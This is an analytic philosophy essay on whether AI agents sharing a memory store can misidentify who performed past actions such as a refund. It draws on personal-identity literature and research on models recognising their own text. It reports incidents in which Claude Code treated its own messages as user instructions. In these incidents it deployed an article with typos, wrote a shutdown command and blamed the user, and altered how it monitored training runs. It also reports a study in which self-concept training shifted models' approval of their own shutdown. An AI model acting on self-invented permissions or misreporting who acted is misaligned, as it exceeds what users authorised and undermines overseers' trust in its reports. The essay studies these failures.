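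Coliva and Wright could reply that they meant only that the listener would have to withdraw her claim, and that they took no position on what she would still know. Morgan answers that this would no longer be misidentification, because a person who misidentifies someone still gets something right, in this case that someone was on a ship.

A doubter could also say, more neutrally, "That memory may not come from your own past," which doesn't imply that it comes from anybody else's. But an ordinary listener would then have little reason to think that somebody had been on a ship, since she knows of no one who has received another person's memories. Neutral wording therefore seems to favour Morgan in the human case, unless memory transplants are common where the listener lives.

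### An itch caused by someone else's pain

Morgan's main comparison comes from another of Smith's examples. Whenever one person is in pain, he presses a button that makes a second person itch. She mistakes the itch for a pain and judges, "I am in pain." Her judgment is false, but somebody else is in pain, and his pain caused her judgment. Yet it would be odd to say that she detected a pain and was wrong only about whose it was, because what she felt was an itch.

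A causal link to another person is therefore not enough for misidentification. Morgan thinks the same is true of transplanted memories. Someone else's voyage gives a woman the impression that she was on a ship, which leads her to a false belief about herself, but this does not amount to detecting somebody's voyage.

The itch gives the second person no details of the pain, whereas Parfit's Jane had an accurate impression of lightning striking a bell tower and a tugboat. Those who think that Jane acquires knowledge of Paul's past can cite the accuracy of her impression. But Morgan's comparison still refutes anyone who relies on the causal link alone.

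Morgan had earlier proposed testing for Pryor's kind of mistake by asking whether a person could know from her evidence that someone was F even if she was wrong to think that she herself was F. He supported the test with the principle that nobody can gain knowledge by inference from a falsehood. McGlynn objected with an example from Ted Warfield. A speaker counts 67 people in a room that contains 66, and infers that his 100 handouts will be enough. He seems to know this, although he inferred it from a wrong count.

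Morgan suggests that the speaker may really be relying on the true belief that there are roughly 67 people, or may just see that the room holds fewer than 100. But he doesn't expect this reply to persuade everyone. He concedes that his earlier argument is not fully convincing and assumes from then on that people can gain knowledge from a falsehood. He also doubts that there is one correct definition of which-misidentification.

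Morgan's new argument is that anyone who says memory is open to misidentification must say the same about pain, whichever definition they choose. Suppose the definition requires only that a person be reliable about "someone was F". One can imagine a woman whose false memories of ships always come from other people's voyages, so that her impressions reliably indicate that someone had been on a ship. But one can equally imagine a woman whose false pains are always itches caused by other people's pains. If the definition also requires the weaker claim to be reasonable from the person's own point of view, one can suppose that both women know about their condition.

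### What session A should withdraw

Suppose the manager asks session A how it knows that it refunded the order. If it answers "It's in my notes", it uses the word "my" to identify itself as the writer, so that identity is part of its grounds. If it answers "It's in the memory store", the identity may be only a background assumption. In both cases, session A's claim can fail because session B wrote the line.

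To apply the doubt test, the manager tells session A that several sessions write to the store. Session A should then withdraw "I refunded the order" unless it has other evidence. It may keep "one of the sessions refunded it" if only sessions write to the store. If employees write there too, it should keep only "whoever wrote this refunded it".

Morgan's objection about new information makes the manager's exact words important, as a comparison of three possible remarks shows.

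| The manager's remark | "I refunded the order" | "Someone refunded the order" |
|---|---|---|
| "Several sessions write to this store." | Withdraw | Keep, because of the line in the store |
| "You are not the session that refunded the order." | Withdraw | Keep, but partly on the manager's word |
| "Sessions sometimes record refunds that they only planned." | Withdraw | Withdraw until the payment records confirm it |

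The remark about several sessions avoids Morgan's objection because it doesn't mention a refund or imply that anyone made one. Session A's remaining evidence for the refund is therefore the line it had already read. We can check this against the remark about planned refunds, which casts doubt on the line itself and leaves session A with no good reason to believe that anyone refunded the order.

The manager could even say, "You didn't write that line." This implies that the line exists, which session A can already see. But a person with a transplanted memory learns something new and important when told that it comes from somebody else's past.

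### Why written stores are vulnerable even if Morgan is right

Session A could make a mistake like the one about the itch if session B's refund briefly locked the payment system. While looking up a different order, session A might receive an error code, misread it as a confirmation and say, "I've issued a refund." Session B's refund would have caused this false claim, but session A's mistake would be about what the code meant. It would not be mistaken about who made session B's refund, because it never learned of that refund.

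Session A can learn of the refund just from the wording of the line "I refunded order 4417", whereas Morgan's woman with the itch needs to know about her unusual condition before she can infer that someone is in pain.

Wright points out that a person who feels that her legs are crossed can't separate the information that someone's legs are crossed from the information that they are hers. Session A's information can be separated in this way. The line records the refund, but anything that suggests session A wrote the line, such as the instruction that describes the folder as its own memory, comes from outside the line.

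This makes the refund case simpler than the footprints case. "The writer of this line refunded order 4417" is informative, so Wright's complaint about tautologies doesn't apply, and session A's mistake is an ordinary misidentification. A note that reads only "order 4417: refund complete" is closer to the footprints, because nothing in it identifies its writer as the one who made the refund. If session A concludes from that note that it must have made the refund itself, it reasons much as the walker does.

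Morgan's account of human memory is therefore compatible with the view that claims based on a written store are open to misidentification. His argument that memory and pain must be treated alike does not rule out a session reading a sentence and mistaking another writer's "I" for its own.

Misidentification can also lead to a true claim. McGlynn points out that someone who mistakes a stranger for Lisa may say that Lisa sees a barn when Lisa happens to be looking at one somewhere else. Similarly, suppose that sessions A and B both refund order 4417 by mistake, and only B makes a note. After its refund has dropped out of its context, A reads B's note, takes it for its own and says, "I refunded your order." The claim is true by luck, and a manager who checks only whether A made a refund will not discover that the customer received two.

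A session can safely apply some first-person notes to itself, whoever wrote them. McGlynn excludes cases in which the evidence shows that everyone in a group has the property, as when a disease is so infectious that one case means the whole group has it. If a note reads "I can't refund more than $200 without approval" and session A knows that the shop sets the same limit for every session, it can rightly apply the note to itself. The difficulty arises with notes about acts that one session performs and another doesn't.

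On García-Carpintero's account, session A needs a positive reason to think that the line is its own, because in the shop another writer is normal rather than a remote possibility. The likelihood that a given entry is session A's own would be evidence that session A is the writer, but the memory claim would still depend on that identity.

It is less clear whether session A may assume the line is its own before anyone tells it about the other sessions. If only the information A has counts, the assumption is reasonable until then. If the way the store is actually set up counts, the assumption stopped being reasonable when session B gained access.

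Morgan's arguments may still apply when one model's information reaches another without any text to read, as in Xu's experiment with shared caches. An experimenter who tried the doubt test there could say "That may not have been your priority", which leaves the question open, but would have to avoid "That was the other agent's priority", because the model could learn from the remark that another agent had held it.

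## The view that "I" can cover every session that shares the memory

Session A's claim "I refunded your order" is false only if "I" refers to session A alone. The shop's owner may take "I" to refer to the assistant, because she set up one assistant with one name and one memory. That assistant did refund the order, so on this reading the claim is true.

Salje's argument about memory transplants gives some support to the view that "I" can cover every session that shares the memory, because it shows that the rule for what "I" refers to is less definite than it looks. She wrote about people, so applying her argument to sessions is an inference.

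### Three ways to be the thinker of a thought

On a widely accepted view, "I" in a thought refers to whoever thinks that thought. Salje accepts this rule but notes that philosophers word it in different ways. Some mention the person who uses "I", some the person who produces the thought, and some the subject whose thought it is. The wording rarely matters, because these are normally the same person.

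The philosopher John Campbell distinguished two senses in which a thought can belong to someone, in order to make sense of a delusion. Some people with schizophrenia report that somebody else has put thoughts into their minds. This sounds contradictory, since a thought in a person's own mind is surely hers. Campbell argued that it can be hers in one sense, because she can report it by introspection, and somebody else's in another, because somebody else formed it.

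Salje distinguishes three roles a person can have in relation to a thought. The entertainer of a thought is the person who can report it by introspection. The neural thinker is the person whose brain sustains it. The author is the person whose experiences, beliefs and concerns gave it its content.

The transplant separates these roles. Larry entertains the thought "I was in the Sagrada Familia", but Earl is its author. Larry's mind may fill in some of the scene, but the claim to have been there comes entirely from Earl's visit.

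The neural thinker is harder to identify. The grafted tissue now works as part of Larry's brain, which suggests it is his. But it grew in Earl's head, and Earl might only have lent it to Larry for the experiment. There may be no single right answer, just as people can disagree about whose heart a transplanted heart is.

"I" could therefore refer to Larry, to Earl or to nobody in particular. Salje argues that Larry doesn't misidentify anyone in any of these cases, but for a different reason each time:

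- If "I" refers to Larry, his claim is false, but his impression only ever gave him grounds for a claim about himself, as Evans thought.
- If "I" refers to Earl, the claim is true, because Earl was there.
- If "I" refers to nobody in particular, the claim is defective, but Larry can't have confused the person he calls "I" with somebody else, because there is no such person.

Salje doubts that any one reading of the rule is the correct one. People learned to use "I" where one person fills all three roles, so their use of it doesn't settle which role matters most. In an odd case like Larry's, the context may make one reading more natural than the others.

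### Who fills these roles for an agent

Session A comes closest to entertaining the claim about the refund, because it has the line in its context and produces the reply.

The author might be session B, which made the refund and wrote the line. Session A's "I" would then refer to session B, and its claim would be true. But Larry receives Earl's thought ready-made, while session A reads a sentence and composes a reply, so there is some reason to count session A as the author too. Even if session B is the author, "I" refers only to session B and still doesn't cover both sessions.

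The counterpart of the brain could be the hardware or the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Hardware is a poor candidate because, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?*, one conversation can move between servers in different states, and a single chip can process several conversations at once. The weights are a better candidate because sessions A and B share them, but every other company that uses the model shares them too. If "I" refers to the weights, session A can also take credit for refunds in shops it has no record of.

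Salje's conclusion that immunity holds on every reading doesn't apply to the store. Her argument for the first reading depends on Larry getting no information about anyone else from his impression, whereas session A learns from the line that somebody made the refund. So if "I" refers to session A, misidentification is still possible. Session A avoids it only if "I" refers to something else or to nothing definite, and a claim about nothing definite is of little use to a customer asking about her money.

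### Sessions that split and sessions that share a store

Shoemaker imagined a man named Jones who splits like an amoeba into two people, the narrator and Jones II. They can't both be Jones, because then they would be the same person. Shoemaker concluded only that the narrator is Jones if anyone now alive is. He was willing to say that both men remember Jones's acts from the inside, but found it awkward to say that both remember doing them.

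Software can split a session in much the same way. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss copying in *How to Count AIs* as one reason it is hard to count AI agents. Somebody may copy only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Suppose a session refunds an order, and the shop's software then copies its conversation into two new sessions, one to answer the customer and one to write to the warehouse. Each has the refund command in its context. If the original session has stopped, nothing has a better claim to having made the refund than these two, so each can say "I refunded it" with about as much right as Jones's successors.

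Beckmann and Butlin's account strengthens this comparison. For each new token, a model draws on the data in its key-value cache. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to the 100 tokens before it. Beckmann and Butlin argue that some of these links carry states that resemble beliefs and intentions. When a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rereads the transcript and rebuilds almost identical data. A copied session could therefore recover nearly everything that shaped the original session's next step.

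Session A gets only one line of text from session B, and reading it doesn't rebuild the internal states that led session B to make the refund. The line is more like the few memories that a patient receives from a donor in Shoemaker's blood transfusion example. Shoemaker didn't think those memories would make the patient and the donor the same person. Session B may also still be running. If so, it has a better claim to have made the refund, and session A can't even say, "If anyone now running made the refund, I did."

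Shoemaker's case of two people who merge is closer to a session that opens with the full transcripts of both A and B. Brown and Smith become one person, who recalls both of their pasts from the inside. Shoemaker saw serious objections to saying that this person is either Brown or Smith, but if anyone alive is Brown or Smith, it is this person. "I checked the order and refunded it" would suit a session with both transcripts better than one that has read only the consolidated entry.

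### Larger candidates

Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) complain in *Counting (on) large language models* that much writing about these systems takes for granted what counts as one system but has no framework for counting them. Proposals for what counts as one range from part of a single conversation to every copy of a model.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation. This entity can last through the whole conversation even if the hardware changes, and Chalmers allows it to survive a change of model as well. Beckmann and Butlin, however, think that if the model changes, the conversation contains two minds, one after the other. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. If another model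 took over after the first two words, it would see those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". On either view, sessions A and B are separate because they are separate conversations.

Beckmann and Butlin take seriously a much broader view, that a mind is the machinery in a model that produces one persona, wherever the model is running. A persona is a stable character that a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. They compare this view to the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an uploaded engineer at once and wipe his memory every day, yet all the copies can seem to be the same man.

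The main objection they see is that no memories, beliefs or intentions pass from one conversation to another. A shared store would pass on some of them, so the shop's sessions fit this view better than ordinary conversations do. But the persona also appears in conversations that have nothing to do with the shop, so this "I", too, covers too many conversations.

Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals so that the law can deter AI systems from causing harm. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. But if both twins are happy whenever either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

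By this test, sessions A and B could count as one agent if they both want the shop's customers to get the right refunds. But if each session wants to be the one that helps the customer, another session's success wouldn't satisfy it. Arbel and colleagues point out that copies with goals of this kind could be entirely separate agents.

This view comes closest to what the owner means by "my assistant", which is defined by its job, its instructions and its store. The store alone would be a weak basis for treating the sessions as one. Even Parfit, who used quasi-memory to explain personal identity, required far more psychological connections than a few lines of text provide.

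Language models don't seem to use such a wide "I" unless they are trained to. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. Hao and Ho then trained separate versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" in a particular way. The share of yes answers was 70% for versions that learned to identify with their weights, 83% for those that learned to identify with their preferences, and zero for those that learned to identify with one running process.

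These results suggest that a developer could teach an agent to use "I" for the whole assistant, though they don't show which definition is correct. The experiment is closer to Jones's case than to a shared store, because the other deployment had the same context. Hao and Ho also didn't ask about past acts.

Such training could also change more than the agent's choice of words. Versions that identified with their weights approved a plan to shut them down in 74% of answers when an identical deployment would take over their work, but in only 18% when an unrelated one would. The untrained models approved in 47% and 58% of answers, respectively.

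### Testing the wide "I" on the refund case

Whether session A's claim is true depends on which sessions "I" covers. The table compares three versions of the case. In the last one, session B works for a courier company and shares a scratchpad with the shop's agent.

| What "I" refers to | Same model, shared store | Different models, shared scratchpad | Different employers, shared scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
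| The session | False | False | False |
| The model's weights | True | False | True only if both run the same model |
| The shop's assistant | True | True if both sessions count as parts of it | False |
| Everything that writes to the shared text | True | True | True |

The wide "I" works best in the original case, where both sessions have the same model, instructions and employer. It also makes sense of the consolidated entry, since the assistant both checked the order and refunded it. And if the shop switches to a newer model on Friday, its assistant can still say on Saturday that it made Monday's refund, which would be false if "I" referred to the weights.

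The wide "I" causes trouble when two sessions run at once. Session A may tell a customer "I'm not issuing any refunds at the moment" while session B is issuing one. Shoemaker found it unattractive to say that one person could be in two places with two different states of mind. Beckmann and Butlin are less troubled by this in the case of personas, and compare two branches of one mind that believe different things to a person who believes different things at different times.

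That comparison may explain how one assistant can hold conflicting beliefs, but it doesn't make session A's statement true of the whole assistant. In that statement, "I" has to mean the session. If session A says "I'm looking at your order now, and I refunded it on Monday", the first "I" means the session and the second means the whole assistant. This may be acceptable, since the philosopher Murray Shanahan has suggested that what a model's "I" refers to could vary with the context. But the customer can't tell that the meaning has changed mid-sentence.

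Sessions that run different models have different weights and may have different personas. They might still belong to one assistant if they do one job for one shop, as employees belong to one department. But people in a department usually say "we" rather than "I" when they talk about each other's work.

The wide "I" does worst when the agents work for different people. Suppose the courier has lost the parcel, and the two companies' agents use the scratchpad to settle the claim. The courier's agent pays the customer and writes "I refunded order 4417". The shop's agent reads this and tells the customer, "I refunded your order." She will think that the shop paid, and if the payment fails she will complain to the wrong company.

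Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identification" for connecting each AI's acts to the people behind it. The law needs this so that nobody has to answer for what another person's AI did. An "I" that covers both agents hides which people are behind each act.

### Whether a wider "I" says less

Critics of the wide "I" can object that it protects session A's claim by removing most of its content. If "I" refers to everything that writes to the store, session A can't mistake another writer for itself, because "I" covers them all. But "I refunded your order" then means only that something that writes to the store refunded it, which is roughly what session A could still say after the manager told it about the other sessions.

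If "I" refers more narrowly to the shop's assistant, the claim is more informative, but it can again misidentify who acted. If an employee made the refund and wrote the line, session A would be right that somebody refunded the order but wrong that the assistant did. So the claim has at most de facto immunity to this error. The owner could avoid the error by counting the employee as part of the assistant, but she would then be crediting her software with a person's work.

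A defender of the wide "I" can reply that claims about a whole organisation are often informative. A shop clerk who says "We sent your parcel on Monday" may not know who packed it, but she has told the customer what he wanted to know. Most customers who ask about a refund likewise only want to know whether the shop has sent the money. Similarly, Arbel and colleagues note that a corporation can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if nobody has identified the employee.

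An auditor may also need to know which session made the refund. Suppose session B refunded the order although the customer never returned the goods. To find out why, the auditor has to know what was in session B's context. Session A's "I refunded it" is true of the assistant, but it directs her to session A's conversation, which contains nothing about the decision. If she asks session A why it didn't wait for the goods, it can only guess or look for more notes.

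When the clerk says "we", she warns the customer that she may have to ask a colleague about the details. A speaker who says "I" suggests that they can answer for the act. Session A could make the same wide claim without suggesting this by saying "We refunded your order" or "Our records show that the shop's assistant refunded your order."

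## Whether models can tell their own past output from others'

An agent needs some way to tell which past words and acts were its own, whichever sessions "I" refers to. On the testimony view, for instance, something besides the text must mark the earlier steps in a context as the agent's own.

Researchers have looked for such a mark in language models. They have mostly tested whether models recognise their own words, not acts such as refunds, so applying their results to session A is an inference.

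### Writing a text and reading the same text

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step picks one. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the software then appends the chosen token to the context, and the model computes the next probabilities from the longer context. The model therefore receives the token it has just produced as input, like a token from anyone else.

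Suppose session A replies to a customer, "Your parcel left on Friday." In a second run, the conversation is identical up to that point, but an engineer types that sentence into the reply instead. The model computes its internal state at each token from that token and the ones before it. The tokens are the same in both runs, so the internal states are too, and they can't be used to tell whether the model or the engineer wrote the sentence.

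*notes on transformer consciousness*, a speculative post about what language models might experience, states this argument most clearly: no component of the model can tell whether it is generating a text or reading it. This point doesn't depend on any claim about experience, and researchers rely on it in ordinary technical work. For *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), they had models write answers, then fed each answer back in with its question to record the internal states.

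In practice the states may differ slightly, because the systems that run a model can introduce small numerical variations. These experiments give no sign that models use such variations to tell who wrote a text.

However, the states do contain a prediction of the next word. If the engineer had typed "Your parcel left on bread", the model would have given "bread" almost no chance just before it appeared, which suggests that somebody else chose the word. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model that can tell its own words from words inserted into its output must be estimating how likely it was to produce them.

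### How well a text fits the model

An estimate of this kind can support a conclusion about who wrote a text. If there are only two possible writers, the model and someone else, the rule is:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance that the model would write this text ÷ chance that the other writer would)

If the model and one other writer were equally likely at the start to have written the text, and the model was four times as likely as the other writer to produce it, the odds become four to one that the model wrote it. The model can then be 80% confident that it wrote the text, but it infers this from evidence rather than remembering writing it.

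Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, suggests that models do something like this calculation, though his evidence is correlational. He showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. The probability of the answer "Me" was about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for summaries by people.

The model was about as likely to claim summaries by its base version, which had not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant. It also denied writing some text that it had written. When G. told the model to write as a librarian and then asked the ordinary assistant about the result, the probability of "Me" was 0.89. When he told it to write as a pirate, the probability was 0.05, although the same weights had produced both texts. The model's answers seem to have depended on whether the text was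 something it would write, rather than whether it had written it.

Predictability can't be the whole explanation. The model could predict famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very well, but it correctly denied having written them.

Other studies have found much weaker recognition, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes the question as contested. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), researchers asked ten models whether they had written various texts. Most scored below a baseline of 90%, and most rarely said a text was theirs. When the researchers asked which of the ten models had written a text, the answers were close to random. A model that nearly always answers "no" may still process its own text differently from other text, but asking it questions would not reveal this.

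In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured that difference without asking the models anything. They used entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. It is zero when the model is certain and about 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens.

G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts, and had each model read all the answers. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was almost zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion. Part of the explanation is that an improbable word makes a model less certain about what comes next, and a model assigns higher probability to its own words than to another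 model's.

The effect also depends on training. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B didn't show it. OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, first showed it only for text in the assistant's own turn. After a later stage of training on preferences between answers, OLMo-3 also showed it for text in the user's turn and for unlabeled text. This matters for a memory store because an agent reads its notes as files rather than as part of its own turn.

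Lower uncertainty doesn't show that a model can say who wrote something. In another experiment, G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, describe it and then report whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. They replaced the model's stored data for the question with data from a request to describe haggis. Although the model had chosen the food itself, it then reported that someone else had supplied its opening words. They could produce this false report in all eight subject areas they tried, although the best moment to make the change varied.

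G. and Lindsey then separated the part of this kind of change that involved surprise and uncertainty from the rest. That part alone did not change the model's report, but the rest reversed it. The report therefore used a different mechanism from the one that made the model less uncertain about its own text. An agent might likewise process another model's note with more uncertainty than its own and still tell a customer that it wrote the note.

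G. and Lindsey caution that they tested models well behind the leading ones and didn't test agents at work. An agent's context mixes its own words with files, search results and program output, and nobody knows how well the effect holds in such a mixture.

### Why fit can't separate two sessions of one model

In the version of the refund case with different models, session A might notice that the line in the scratchpad doesn't sound like its own writing and infer that another model wrote it. But "I refunded order 4417" is so short and plain that almost any model might have written it. A long handoff note would give session A more text to judge by.

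In the original case, sessions A and B run the same model with the same settings. If they also do the same kind of work, they were equally likely to write the line. The ratio in the rule above is then one, so reading the line doesn't change the odds. If eight such sessions write to the store equally often, session A should assign a probability of one in eight to having written the line, however familiar it sounds.

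This limit is an inference from the experiments, but it follows from how models work and doesn't depend on the accuracy of any one measurement. Everything session A computes on Tuesday depends on the model's weights and what is in its context. If neither contains anything from Monday except the line itself, session A will be in the same state whether it or session B wrote the line. A larger model, or one better trained to recognise its own text, would have the same problem.

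The content of a note can still help identify which session wrote it. If only session B handles refunds, a note about a refund probably came from session B. But anyone who knew how the shop divides its work could infer this, so the inference doesn't require session A to have special access to its own past.

A model can correctly recognise its own wording and still be wrong about who acted. For example, a Claude model could write a consolidated entry such as "I checked the order and refunded it" without having done either. Another Claude session might find the wording familiar and take this as a sign that it did both. Conversely, if the shop's owner changed her assistant's tone of voice a lot on Tuesday, the assistant might disown notes about work it did on Monday.

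This is somewhat encouraging for defenders of the wide "I", because G. describes what he measured as recognition of the Assistant persona, which sessions A and B share. But other shops' sessions share that persona too, so the cue doesn't identify this shop's assistant any better than it identifies session A.

### Traces that a store leaves behind

During a conversation, a model may be able to use more than the text to tell whether an output was its own. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested this on the company's Claude models. He gave a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the models typically said it was an accident.

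Lindsey next added the pattern of activity that represents bread to the model's internal states as it read the sentence, without changing the visible conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident much less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the reply, while the model was reading the question about it.

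Lindsey concludes that the model checks its earlier internal states, which he calls its prior "intentions", to see whether it had been about to say the word. If it instead worked out afresh what it would have said, changing those states should affect its answer less. Among the models he tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. When he asked Opus 4.1 in a separate experiment whether it noticed a planted thought, it succeeded only about 20% of the time.

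The blogger kindgracekind objects that altering a model's internal states may change what it later reports without revealing how it normally recognises its own words. A fairer test would leave the internal states alone, for example by adding spaces before text the model has already written and checking whether recognition gets worse. Lindsey's experiment counts against the simplest version of this objection, because the same alteration had little effect when he made it after the reply. Models may still normally rely on the style of the text for the most part and use their earlier states only a little.

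If Lindsey is right, a running conversation contains something like the memory trace that Martin and Deutscher required, and a memory store doesn't. The software can keep the model's internal states while the conversation lasts, or rebuild them from the full transcript. The store keeps only the note, and reading it doesn't restore those states. This is true even if session A made the refund itself and reads the note after the software has removed that part of the conversation.

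Even a running conversation may lose some of these traces, so that a model can see what it said but not the reasoning that led to it. According to documentation quoted in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a collection of posts and comments, earlier Claude models lose their private reasoning from previous turns, while newer ones keep it by default. OpenAI's documentation also describes reasoning tokens as discarded.

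These results support the testimony view's distinction between context and store, but they don't show that a trace guarantees a model is right about who acted. In Lindsey's experiment, the word "bread" did appear in the conversation, and the model was wrong only about who had chosen it, a misidentification caused by the planted trace. The models in Xu's experiment that read a partner's cache may have erred in a similar way, because they received the partner's internal data along with the information in it. A trace therefore seems to give a model at most de facto immunity, which lasts only while nobody tampers with or shares its internal states.

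A developer could remove that immunity without editing the internal states. She could open session A with session B's full transcript, presented as session A's own earlier turns. Since the same text produces nearly the same states, session A would reconstruct what session B intended when it made the refund. If session A then checked whether it had intended the refund, it would find that it had, whichever session had made it. The check therefore couldn't tell session A whether the refund was its own.

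### Who said what in one conversation

When the conversation is still in its context, an agent can also use the labels that chat software puts around each message to show whether it came from the user, the assistant or a tool. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) says that a model might track who is speaking either by these labels or by the content, since a short instruction probably comes from the user and a block of structured data probably comes from a tool. Using the content works even without labels, but it fails when a message from one source resembles those from another.

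*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that some chat models have an internal "self-index" that distinguishes their own messages from everyone else's. When researchers installed it in a user's message, models claimed to have written that message. Twelve of the models in the study had no such index. Session A receives its notes as a tool result, so such an index would presumably not mark them as its own, even if session A had written them.

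Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested how well models keep track of whether they made up a word or were given it. They adapted a task from research on people, who also sometimes think that someone else supplied a word they came up with. In some trials a model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In others it received only the first word and had to make up the second. It then had to say whether the second word was its own or supplied.

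When asked immediately, all six models correctly identified their own words every time. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to the word still being in the context. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from about chance to 100%, partly because some models had miscopied the word.

In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions, in the same conversation, about where the words had come from. Without feedback, they correctly identified 38% of their own words and 76% of the supplied ones. They did worse than guessing on their own words because they tended to say that a word was supplied, whoever had produced it. Averaged over both kinds of word, they were right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

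On average, the models labelled 38% of their own words and 24% of the supplied ones as "mine". There were equal numbers of each, which implies that about 62% of the words they claimed were their own. Their stated confidence didn't help identify the correct claims, because it was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones once other factors were taken into account.

Telling the models after each answer whether they were right made them claim more words as their own but hardly changed their overall accuracy. With this feedback, they correctly identified about 57% of their own words and about 57% of the supplied ones. Accuracy differed widely between models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, could tell its own words from supplied ones fairly well even without feedback, while most of the others could barely do so. With feedback, the smallest model began to give the wrong answer systematically.

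The six models were open-weight versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which Google and Meta released between December 2024 and April 2025. The smallest had 12 billion parameters, and all are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would make this mistake. But they show that a model can have the conversation in its context and still use it incorrectly. In the scratchpad variant described earlier, session A seemed able to check its context for a refund command. That check may fail if the command is far back in a long conversation.

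More recent models are also inconsistent. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that attribution varied by setting, and that some models claimed successful work as their own more readily than failed work. A manager trying to find out which session caused some damage would have particular reason to distrust an agent with that tendency.

### When Claude Code credited its own words to the user

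In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes a working agent making this kind of mistake. He asked Claude Code to preview an article and point out its five worst errors. It found five bad typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

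In another case, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether it should retry the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, thanking itself and saying he would check the remaining routes by hand.

Dwyer returned to the subject a few months later, after other people had reported similar incidents. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to shut down a server and then insisted that the instruction came from the user. In another, it asked whether to commit its changes to a project and treated its own question as permission.

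These are mistakes about the user, so immunity wouldn't rule them out. But they show that an agent can lose track of its own words within a single conversation, even without a shared store. The consequences can be serious, since an agent that mistakes its own suggestion for the user's instruction may act on it without the user's permission.

People disagree about whether the model or the software around it was at fault. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) argued that the software labelled Claude's internal messages as messages from the user, which would explain why Claude was so sure the user had written them. On this account, Claude correctly read a conversation that was mislabelled.

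Dwyer later added an update that casts doubt on his explanation. Readers had seen similar behaviour with other models and programs, including ChatGPT's website, often when a conversation was close to the model's maximum length. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user of Cursor, another coding program, also complained that an agent had acted on messages the user never sent. A fault in Claude Code's software alone would not explain these reports.

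More evidence points towards the model. According to *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Claude Code did the same thing while monitoring training runs on its own. Between checks, it wrote itself messages that began with a label for a human speaker, then followed them by changing how it monitored the runs. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One commenter suggested that the model had also learned to predict what users say, while another thought that the labels separating the speakers had somehow failed.

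A model could make this mistake even if every label was correct. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when the style of a message conflicts with its label, the model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style. "Please deploy" is what a user would write, so Claude may have represented the message as Dwyer's even though Claude wrote it.

Screenshots of the conversations can't show whether the software or Claude caused the error, because they don't include the labels that the model received. An engineer would need the exact text that the software sent to the model. If that text labelled "Please deploy" as Dwyer's message, the software gave Claude a false record of who had spoken. If it labelled the message as Claude's own, Claude had the right information and still named the wrong speaker.

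## Whether authorship records can secure claims about past actions

An engineer can find out who wrote "Please deploy" if the software accurately labeled every message with its author. A memory store could label its entries the same way. If the line about the refund included the name of the session that wrote it, session A would not have to guess from the wording whether the line was its own.

The views described so far differ on how much reliable authorship records would achieve. They would satisfy someone who regards stored records as testimony, but someone who wants a record to do what memory does for people will ask for more, because people can say "I did it" from memory without first working out who did it.

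### What a store can record

Provenance is information about who or what wrote a record, when, and from which sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, lists what software should save with each memory. The list includes the writer, the time, the kind of source, the supporting evidence and the operation that produced the memory, such as summarising. Session B's line would then come with B's ID, Monday's date and a link to the refund command in B's log. The link matters because the writer's name alone doesn't show that the writer made the refund.

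Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe MemClaw, a commercial memory service for groups of agents that records the writer of each entry. They name four ways in which shared memory can fail:

- **Unauthorized leakage:** an agent retrieves an entry that it has no right to see.
- **Stale propagation:** an agent keeps using old information after another agent has updated it.
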